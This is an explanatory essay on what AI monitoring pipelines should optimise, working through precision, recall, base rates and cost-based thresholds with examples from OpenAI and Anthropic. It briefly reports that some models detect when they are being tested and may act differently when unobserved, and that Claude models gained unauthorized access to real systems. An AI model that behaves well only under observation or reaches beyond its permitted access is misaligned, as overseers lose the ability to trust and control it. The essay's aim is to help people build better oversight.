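# Choosing what an AI oversight process should maximize

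## What a monitoring pipeline does and the four things it could maximize

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, look for harm in how people use the models and in how the models behave. They do this with a monitoring pipeline, which is a chain of automatic checks and human reviews. The pipeline takes in everything that passes through the service and flags a small part of it as possibly harmful. It ends with a decision to leave each flagged item alone, block it, ban the user, or call the police. The harms range from spam and fraud through malware and child sexual abuse material to planned violence and help with biological weapons.

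A model still needs monitoring after release, even if it was tested beforehand. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards body NIST. A model can answer the same request differently each time, controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they act differently when they are not.

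But a pipeline misses some real harm and flags some harmless use. Reducing either kind of error takes more of reviewers' time, more computing power, or accepting more of the other kind. So whoever runs a pipeline has to decide what to tune it for.

### From log to appeal

Suppose a user spends an hour asking a chatbot about an office building, its staff's working hours, and then weapons. The user may be researching a thriller or planning an attack. The service logs the conversation so it can be checked later. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories and is often a small AI model, gives the text a score for planned violence, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is above the company's threshold of 0.7, so the conversation becomes an alert.

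OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does after an automatic check raises an alert. Trained staff read the conversation in context, including the user's behavior over time, because the check can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. They can dismiss the alert, find a violation, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. In some pipelines, a larger and slower AI model reviews the alert before people do.

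The company then responds, with measures that range from mild to severe. In the mildest case, the conversation continues but the system adds instructions that steer Claude's answer, as Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes for a user who seems to want spam or malware. Anthropic can also stop the answer entirely, warn the user or close the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists limits on sharing content as another option. For violence, OpenAI also bans the user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people.

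Banned users can appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for July to December 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this is a poor guide to how many bans were wrong, because most banned users do not appeal and the figure leaves out innocent users among them.

The example so far concerns misuse, where a person tries to do harm with a model that works as designed. A pipeline can also look for misbehavior by the model, meaning harmful actions that no user asked for. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Banning a user does not stop a model that misbehaves on its own. Detection also differs, because a malicious user may disguise a request, whereas a model may behave well only when it recognizes that someone is monitoring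 it. Rao and colleagues single out this kind of deceptive behavior by models as a barrier to security monitoring.

Checks also differ in when they run. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once in real time, each looking for a different type of harm. They can prevent harm, but they have to be fast and rely only on what has happened so far in the conversation. Other checks run afterwards. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries together, which can expose, for instance, an automated influence campaign whose messages look innocent individually. These later checks can use more information, but they often come too late to stop the first harm and can only help prevent further harm.

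### Counting the errors

Take an invented service that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. At its present threshold the classifier flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. The day then looks like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 (false alarms) | 989,901 (rightly left alone) | 999,900 |
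| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Textbooks call the four inner cells true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. All the usual measures come from dividing one number in the table by another:

- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all conversations that are really harmful: 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the pipeline catches: 90 / 100, or 90%.
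- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags: 9,999 / 999,900, or 1%.
- The flag rate is the share of all conversations that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 10,089 / 1,000,000, or about 1.01%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real incidents: 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%.

People confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. This pipeline has a false-positive rate of about 1%, meaning it flags about 1% of harmless conversations, but 99% of its alerts are false because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one.

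Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not on the list. For this service it is (90 + 989,901) / 1,000,000, or 99.0%. A system that flagged nothing would score higher, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful conversations. Google's introductory course on machine learning gives a milder example, in which 1% of items are positive and a model that always answers "negative" scores 99%, and it advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

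A real company can fill in the table's alert column once reviewers have decided each alert, but it can only estimate the other column. Any recall figure it reports is therefore an estimate.

The operator can change the numbers in the table by moving the threshold. Suppose the invented service raises it, so that it catches 70 harmful conversations with 2,000 false alarms. About 8,000 harmless users a day no longer trigger an alert, but 20 more harmful conversations go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. This is why precision and recall, as Google puts it, "often show an inverse relationship". Whether the change is an improvement depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the table doesn't show.

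A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. If it catches 95 with 2,000 false alarms, it has 5 misses instead of 10 and about 8,000 fewer false alarms than the old one had at its original setting. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with, raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to computing costs. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic, a drop of 87%, for roughly 1% of extra computing. In Anthropic's tests it also let less harmful material through. Better engineering can therefore remove part of the tradeoff between the two errors. But every classifier built so far still has a threshold, so the company has to choose where to set it for the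 classifier it currently has.

### Four objectives and the people who favor them

The most obvious thing to maximize is recall, the share of harm that the pipeline catches. This is likely to appeal to developers whose models could contribute to a catastrophe, because a single miss may do more harm than annoying any number of users. Anthropic acted on this reasoning when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them, because the knowledge that helps a researcher develop a medicine could also help someone build a biological weapon, and skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

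Two details limit how far that case generalizes. A false alarm did little harm, because the system passed the user's question to Opus 5, a less capable model, and nobody lost an account over it. Anthropic also moved away from the extreme in August 2026, when it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut these handovers by about 85% in its own testing. It checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figures for before and after, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin. Recall is also hard to measure when real cases are rare. Google notes that it means little when there are only one or two real positives to count, and a service may never see more than that for the very worst harms.

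The strongest advocates of precision are people concerned about users who are wrongly flagged. Graham Smith, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, makes the case in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article about plans by the British communications regulator Ofcom for automatic detection on online platforms. An automatic tool has access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, but for many offences guilt depends on circumstances outside the platform. The more such a tool catches, the more lawful speech it typically catches as well, and Smith argues that it does not take many false positives to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression. His argument concerns posts on social platforms, but it applies at least as strongly to private conversations with a chatbot. A service that has a large general public as its users, and that bans people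 or reports them to the authorities because of an alert, has good reason to want its alerts to be right.

Someone who runs a review team will probably care most about throughput, the number of cases that reviewers decide in a given time. The invented service produces 10,089 alerts a day. If its staff can decide only 2,000 of them, the other 8,000 or so protect nobody, however good the classifier is. A company whose use grows faster than its staff will probably be in this position. Rao and colleagues list scaling human monitoring during rapid rollouts among the main barriers in the field, and they quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Ofcom's code of practice, as SCL quotes it, also asks platforms to set targets for the time they take to act, along with targets for the accuracy of their decisions.

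The last of the four is cost per incident caught, which is total spending on monitoring divided by the number of incidents it catches. If the budget is fixed, the lowest cost per incident means the most incidents caught, and money spent on one very elusive case could have caught several ordinary ones. The typical supporter is a small company that builds a product on another company's model, for which the real alternative may be no monitoring at all. Participants in NIST's workshops said that organizations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and one spoke of the need for "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical". The measure's weakness is that it counts a spam run and a bomb plot as one incident each.

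Pursuing any one of the four goes wrong if a company ignores the others. A pipeline can get perfect recall by flagging every conversation, perfect precision by flagging only the most blatant conversation of the day, and very high throughput if reviewers dismiss every case unread. People at the workshops brought up Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being informative once someone optimizes for it. Monitoring seems unusually exposed to this problem because the people who judge a pipeline mostly can't see the harm it misses.

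The standard compromise between precision and recall among data scientists is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is close to the lower one when they are far apart. For the invented service, it is about 0.018. F1 weights precision and recall equally. That may be sensible for comparing classifiers in a laboratory, but a company that tunes its pipeline by F1 is deciding how much misses and false alarms matter without considering the consequences of either.

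### What guidance exists

There is no established answer yet to what an oversight process should maximize. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 for its 2026 report, with more than 200 participants from government, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. The search for harmful use falls mostly under security and compliance.

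Across all six kinds, practitioners called for guidance and said they lacked trusted standards for methods and tools. One participant said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. People wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review, and they lacked reliable labeled data for testing their monitors. The report lists how to combine automatic monitoring with human checking as an open question. It also names minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap, even though catching such violations is the most basic job of a pipeline like the one above.

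This evidence records what practitioners said, not how many companies follow each practice. The gap in tracking violations rests on a remark from the workshops that "a lot of orgs" do not monitor for uses such as generating child abuse material, and no count was given. The evidence also dates from the first half of 2025. Large developers have since published a good deal about their safeguards, but these publications describe their own practice and do not provide a standard that another company could follow.

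Regulators have come closer to the question but have not answered it. Ofcom's draft guidance, in the passages SCL quotes, allows a platform to favor recall and add safeguards such as more human review, or to favor precision where errors would harm users' rights. Smith objects that two similar services could reach completely different conclusions about how many false positives are acceptable, and Ofcom concedes that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) cover software that recognizes known intimate images shared without consent, and they keep the flexible wording. A provider must strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", record how it did so, and review the balance at least every six months. Ofcom sets no figure for either measure, but the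 provider must consider, among other things, any information about how common the illegal images are on the service and the proportion of detected images that are false positives.

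## Working out how many alarms will be false

The share of alerts that are false depends largely on how rare the harm is. A company that roughly knows the harm's base rate can estimate that share before it switches a classifier on, and it is usually higher than people expect.

### From base rate to precision

Precision is the probability of harm given an alert. Tests on labeled examples usually measure recall, the probability of an alert given harm. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for converting one to the other.

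Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Of all conversations, a share b × R are harmful and trigger an alert, and a share (1 − b) × F are harmless and trigger one anyway. Those are the only two kinds of alert, so

precision = (b × R) / (b × R + (1 − b) × F)

For the invented service, b is 0.0001, R is 0.9 and F is 0.01. The top of the fraction is 0.00009. The bottom is 0.00009 + 0.009999 = 0.010089. Precision is therefore 0.0089, or about 0.9%, which matches the day's counts of 90 true and 9,999 false alerts.

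The rule is easier to use in odds. Before any check, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies them by R / F, which is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the odds after an alert are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. A ninetyfold increase means the classifier is quite informative, but harm was so unlikely to begin with that it is still unlikely after an alert.

Suppose the company wants half of its alerts to be real. With 90 true alerts a day, it can have only 90 false ones among 999,900 harmless conversations. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, roughly 111 times lower than the present 1%. Raising recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations but kept the 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.99%.

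The table gives precision at 90% recall for several base rates and false-positive rates.

| Base rate | 1% of harmless items flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When harm is ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must be about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Anthropic's second generation of constitutional classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries. At that rate, with 90% recall, the invented service would have about 500 false alarms a day and a precision of 15%.

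The table also shows why the company needs a good estimate of the base rate. If it knows only that harm occurs in somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 conversations, its 1% classifier may produce anywhere from one real case in every 12 alerts to one in every 1,100, which is too wide a range for planning a review team. Checking a random sample of conversations can narrow the estimate of the base rate, although rare harms need very large samples.

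### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security faced this problem long before anyone monitored chatbots. An intrusion detection system searches a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, contrary to what people in the field had thought. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

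The longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applies this to a small site with a few dozen computers and users. The paper assumes that the site writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. About 20 records in a million are therefore relevant, a base rate of 0.002%, which is a fifth of the invented service's.

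Suppose a detector at this site catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 0.001% of harmless activity. About two-thirds of its alarms are then real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless activity, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that a company should compare its false alarms with the number of intrusions it expects to catch. The false-positive rate compares them with all harmless activity, which is so large a total that almost any detector looks good.

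The second part of the argument is about people. Axelsson's site has one security officer, who also has other duties. At the rates he wanted, the officer would get only a handful of alarms a day and could easily look into all of them, but Axelsson worried that the officer would stop believing them if too many were false. He set the limit at about 50% false alarms and thought even that was generous. The arithmetic is certain, but the 50% limit is an educated guess, because he had no experiments from computer security and relied on research about operators of power stations, steel mills and large ships.

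He then compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior generally missed the requirement by more than those that looked for known patterns of attack, some of which nearly met it. Axelsson did not expect the problem to fade, because faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions would probably not increase at the same rate. An AI service that attracts many new harmless users has the same problem. If harmless use of the invented service doubled while harmful use stayed constant, precision would halve without any change to the classifier.

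So far, every alarm has gone straight to a person. A second check, such as a larger AI model, could read each of the 10,089 alerts first. Its job is easier because 0.9% of the conversations it reads are harmful, compared with 0.01% of those the classifier reads. If it also recognizes 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the others, reviewers receive 81 real cases and 100 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%.

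So two ordinary checks in a row can do nearly as well as one extraordinary classifier. But that calculation holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. Both models may wrongly flag a crime novelist's questions about poison for the same reason. If the second check passes on 30% of the first one's false alarms, reviewers get about 3,000 false alarms along with the 81 real cases, and precision is 2.6%. Checks that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two common types of classifier for new child abuse images. One learns from confirmed abuse images. The other combines a nudity detector with an age estimate, and it can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

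Axelsson's conclusion therefore still holds for the people at the end of a pipeline, who face the false alarms that remain after all the automatic checks. It holds much less for the first classifier. Its false alarms use computing power, and a program does not start ignoring alarms after many false ones. Recall is arguably the more important number for that classifier, because conversations it does not flag never reach a later check.

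A company can also collect more evidence by waiting. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring signals makes the system useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. An AI service could, for example, hold off on a ban until the same user triggers a second alert. It would then be judging users instead of conversations, and the error rates for users are different.

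### Conversations, messages and users

If the false-positive rate is 1% per conversation and the errors are independent, someone who has 100 harmless conversations has about a 63% chance of triggering at least one alert (1 − 0.99^100). If the company banned people on the first alert, without a review, it would eventually ban most of its regular customers. At the 0.009% rate that the invented service needs for 50% precision, the chance of at least one alert in 100 harmless conversations is about 0.9%.

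In practice the risks are not independent, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose 2% of harmless users write about topics that trigger an alert in half of their conversations, and the other 98% never trigger one. If everyone is equally active, the average false-positive rate is still 1% per conversation, but all the false alarms fall on the same 2% of users, who may well be nurses, novelists and security researchers. Waiting for a second alert would do little to protect them, because they would soon trigger another.

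Axelsson called the choice of what to count the "unit of analysis problem". The problem is deciding how much data a detector must examine before it can be said to have missed an intrusion. He chose blocks of ten log records. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per block, his site has one false alarm a day. The same rate per record gives ten. A detector that missed nothing would then flag 20 relevant records and 10 harmless ones a day, so two-thirds of the flagged records would be relevant. But those 20 records belong to only two intrusions. An officer who groups them by intrusion has two real cases and ten false alarms, so precision is 17%.

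The unit being scored also affects what a check can find. OpenAI notes that signals of self-harm or harm to others can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A check that scores one message at a time may miss these signals. Scoring a user's whole history gives the check more evidence, but it also gives a harmless user more chances to look suspicious.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT use

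Real base rates for AI services are hard to come by. A rare set appeared in October 2025, when OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for signs of mental distress, counted both by user and by message:

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
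| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, since one person can show several of these signs. These conversations aren't misuse, and OpenAI wants to find them so that ChatGPT responds well, for example by pointing the person to a crisis line or handing over to a safer model. But detecting them poses the same problem as detecting misuse.

A small percentage of a huge service's users is still a lot of people. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the 0.07% into roughly 560,000 users a week, which implies about 800 million users. 0.15% of that total is about 1.2 million.

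For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages, so mistaking one for the other causes a sevenfold error. The two suicide figures can't be compared this way because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure is broader. The message rate for psychosis and mania happens to equal the invented service's base rate, so if a detector had 90% recall and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages, about 0.9% of its flags would again be correct. For users, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%, but that false positive rate is harder to achieve because the detector could wrongly flag only 1% of unaffected users over a whole week of messages.

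OpenAI warns that with events this rare, a small change in how they are measured can change the reported numbers considerably. Suppose, for example, that 0.01% of messages contain signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It would flag 0.019% of all messages, nearly double the true rate. If human reviewers mislabeled one ordinary message in 1,000, they would produce ten times as many false cases as there are real ones.

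Experts disagree about this kind of material. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time. They were judging the model's responses rather than whether a user was ill, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it makes an error rate below one in 1,000 seem ambitious.

OpenAI published no recall or false-positive rate with its estimates, so outsiders can't correct them. It does call the estimates initial and says they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. In a footnote, it says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares the problem to a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate Axelsson used 25 years earlier.

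Because live cases are so scarce, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. At one case in 10,000 messages, someone would have to review about ten million random messages to find 1,000 real examples. On a set of more than 1,000 hard conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automatic grading scored the updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the desired behavior, compared with 27% for the previous version. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but it does not mean that ChatGPT answers 8% of such users badly. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

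### A classifier for child abuse images

The gap between a test set and live traffic matters even more for precision. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on a model's training, performance and weaknesses, for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Platforms find known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. A newly made image has no fingerprint on file, so platforms need a classifier to detect it. OpenAI gives the classifier free to organizations it has vetted. ROOST, which makes free software for safety teams and was a partner in the launch, calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

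The card explains why precision on a held-out test set, meaning examples kept back from training, can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Bayes' rule accounts for much of the difference. Suppose a test set has 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless images, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 900 abusive images and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. With the same error rates on a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, its precision is 0.9%. A claim of "99% precision" in a brochure therefore mostly reflects how the vendor put the test set together.

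Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, so they transfer better from one setting to another. They still depend on what the images are like. A platform full of family beach photos will probably have more false alarms than one for product pictures. Axelsson suspected a similar problem in the largest test of intrusion detectors in his day. The organizers varied the attacks between training and testing but apparently not the harmless background traffic, which may have made the false-alarm rates look lower than they would be in real use.

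OpenAI also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9.

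The new tool is a real improvement, because reviewers look at about half as many images for the same benefit. Its precision depends on the old tool's precision. If 40% of the old tool's flags were right, about 77% of the new tool's are. If the invented service cut its alerts by 48% and still caught 90 harmful conversations, it would have 5,246 alerts and a precision of 1.7%.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results as well, and the figures look wildly different:

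- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was most certain. Precision over all flags would probably be lower.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier.
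- SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This is recall for one kind of material, and it leaves open how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

None of the three figures is a false-positive rate, so they don't show that the tool worked best at SafetyKit and worst at invideo AI. Another platform would need that rate, together with recall and its own base rate, to predict its workload. François and colleagues warned in April 2026, seven months before the launch, that without such data safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, assign reviewers to the wrong work and sometimes abandon a tool.

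To get access to the classifier, organizations must have a way for people to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. This review can remove false alarms, but it doesn't catch images that the classifier misses. According to the card, these misses are unevenly distributed.

*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 39% of the abusive images in the first group and 10–15% in the others, which makes images in the first group 2.5 to 4 times as likely to be missed. A single recall figure would conceal this difference. If a tenth of the abusive images were tagged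 as showing Black people and recall for the rest were 88%, overall recall would still be 85%.

Rodriguez and colleagues add the condition that the test set must be realistic. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and ask it to find the cause and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, so the praise comes partly from a partner, although the numbers are hardly flattering to OpenAI. Other makers of such classifiers publish no comparable cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether their tools are fairer. ROOST also mentions weaker results for images of the youngest children and says the classifier has not yet been tested on video.

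A platform that knows about a gap like this can send the kinds of images its classifier handles badly to human reviewers, or build other safeguards around them, as François and colleagues suggest. Reviewers would have to look at more harmless images, but they would also find children whom the classifier would otherwise miss.

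## Putting a price on each error and deriving the threshold

Whether to read more harmless conversations to find a few more incidents depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a miss. A company that can put even a rough price on each can calculate where to set its threshold.

### The formula

Suppose a classifier gives a conversation a probability p of being harmful, and the company must decide whether to act on it, for example by blocking the answer. If it acts and the conversation is harmless, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_FP. The chance of that is 1 − p. If it does nothing and the conversation is harmful, it pays the cost of a miss, C_FN, and the chance of that is p. Acting is cheaper on average when

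p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which is the same as

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If both errors cost the same, it is 50%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 1%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. When the threshold is below 50%, a company should sometimes act on a case that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

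The harm from each error need not be measured in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, describes how Google weighed such harms for Gmail. Users hate to miss an important email, but deleting an occasional spam message takes them only a second or two. Google therefore tuned its spam filter to misfile 0.05% of good emails and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox. For requests to recover a locked account, Bursztein recommends the opposite balance, because turning away some real owners is better than letting a hacker in.

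Most alerts lead to a review instead of a block, and the company pays for the review whether or not the conversation turns out to be harmful. The rule then becomes simpler. Review a conversation when

p × harm averted > cost of a review

If a review costs $2 and each catch averts $1,000 of harm, the threshold is 2 / 1,000, or 0.2%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule, which is based on a cost model from 1922.

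The first formula gives the same answer if the company counts its costs correctly. A false alarm costs $2. A miss does $1,000 of harm but saves the $2 review, so it is $998 worse than a catch, and the threshold is 2 / (2 + 998), or 0.2%. Reviewing a real incident also costs $2, which is easy to overlook because the money was well spent. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a widely used dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table charged the bank for turning down a good customer but not for turning down a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same cash either way. The mistake hardly changes the threshold for a $2 review, but it would lower it from 50% to 33% for a $500 investigation that averts $1,000 of harm.

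Reviewing a harmful conversation often prevents only part of the harm. If reviewers read it so late that they can prevent only a tenth of $1,000 in damage, the review averts $100 and the threshold rises to 2%. Doctors face the same issue with treatments that only partly work. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally bad side effect. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk is at least 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking at a risk of 5% or more.

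### Four thresholds for one service

Suppose the invented service starts with a high threshold and lowers it in four steps. Every alert gets a $2 review, reviewers recognize every real incident they see, and catching an incident prevents $1,000 of harm. The total loss in the last column is the cost of all reviews plus $1,000 for each incident the service misses, out of 100 a day.

| Step | Conversations flagged | Incidents caught | Precision | Average cost per incident | Cost of each additional incident | Total loss per day |
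| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitoring | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | $100,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 50% | $4 | $4 | $70,120 |
| 2 | 660 | 60 | 9.1% | $22 | $40 | $41,320 |
| 3 | 5,660 | 85 | 1.5% | $133 | $400 | $26,320 |
| 4 | 55,660 | 95 | 0.17% | $1,172 | $10,000 | $116,320 |

A company that wants the lowest cost per incident or insists on 50% precision stops at step 1. If its reviewers can read only 700 conversations a day, it stops at step 2. A company that wants to catch at least 80% of incidents needs step 3, which also has the lowest total loss. At step 4, the company would lose more than it would with no monitoring.

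Under the formula, step 3 is the place to stop. Of the 5,000 conversations it adds to the queue, 25 are harmful, or 0.5%, which is above the 0.2% threshold. Of the 50,000 that step 4 adds, only 10 are harmful, or 0.02%. The service's present setting, with 10,089 alerts and 90 incidents caught, lies between the two steps. It catches five more incidents than step 3 for about $8,900 in additional reviews, or roughly $1,800 each, so at these prices the company should raise its threshold a little.

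The $1,000 is a guess, but a rough guess is enough, because step 3 has the lowest total loss for any value between $400 and $10,000. The range is this wide partly because there are only four steps to choose from. With finer steps, the best threshold would shift within it. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for the simplest method on a related problem, deciding which events in a data stream deserve a call to a language model. With the cost of a miss held constant, that method's best threshold stayed stable while the price of a call varied a hundredfold. A second method was much more sensitive, and its best threshold roughly doubled when the price went from 5 to 10. A company probably only needs to know whether an incident costs closer to $100, $1,000 or $100,000.

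### Average and marginal cost

The average cost in the table covers all the reviews and catches up to that step, whereas the marginal cost, or the cost of each additional incident, covers only those the latest step adds. The two are equal at step 1, but the marginal cost then rises much faster, because a company that lowers its threshold catches the obvious cases first and has to read more and more harmless conversations to find each later one. Bursztein illustrates the same pattern with made-up numbers. Cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, but cutting it again to 0.1% raises the other to 2%.

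Judging a company by its average cost per incident caught rewards it for catching only easy cases. Going from step 1 to step 2 catches 30 more incidents at $40 each, averting $30,000 of harm for $1,200 of reviews, but raises the average from $4 to $22. A manager whose bonus depended on a low average would reject step 2, and would do even better by flagging only the most blatant conversation of the day, for an average of $2. The incidents missed this way probably come from more careful offenders, who may also be more dangerous.

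A low average cost can also hide waste. At the service's present setting, catching an incident costs $224 on average, below the $1,000 a catch is worth, but catching the last five incidents costs nearly twice what those catches are worth.

Fixed costs distort the average further. If running the classifier costs $5,000 a day regardless of the threshold, the averages for the first three steps become $171, $105 and $192, and the lowest is now at step 2. The best threshold has not changed, because the reviews and the harm are the same as before. Marginal cost avoids this problem because it excludes fixed costs. Fixed costs do matter when deciding whether to run the pipeline at all.

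Average cost is useful for comparing two tools that catch about the same number of incidents, such as OpenAI's old and new classifiers for abuse images. But it is a poor way to set a threshold, even on a fixed budget. With $1,320 a day, the invented service can catch 60 incidents at step 2. At step 1, where the average cost is lowest, it would catch 30 and leave $1,200 unspent.

### When the company cannot price the harm

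Many people will refuse to put a dollar value on a case of child abuse, and those who try may disagree by a factor of a thousand. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says the relative costs of errors are extremely difficult to determine, even in financial services, where one might expect it to be easy. There are several ways to set a threshold without naming a price.

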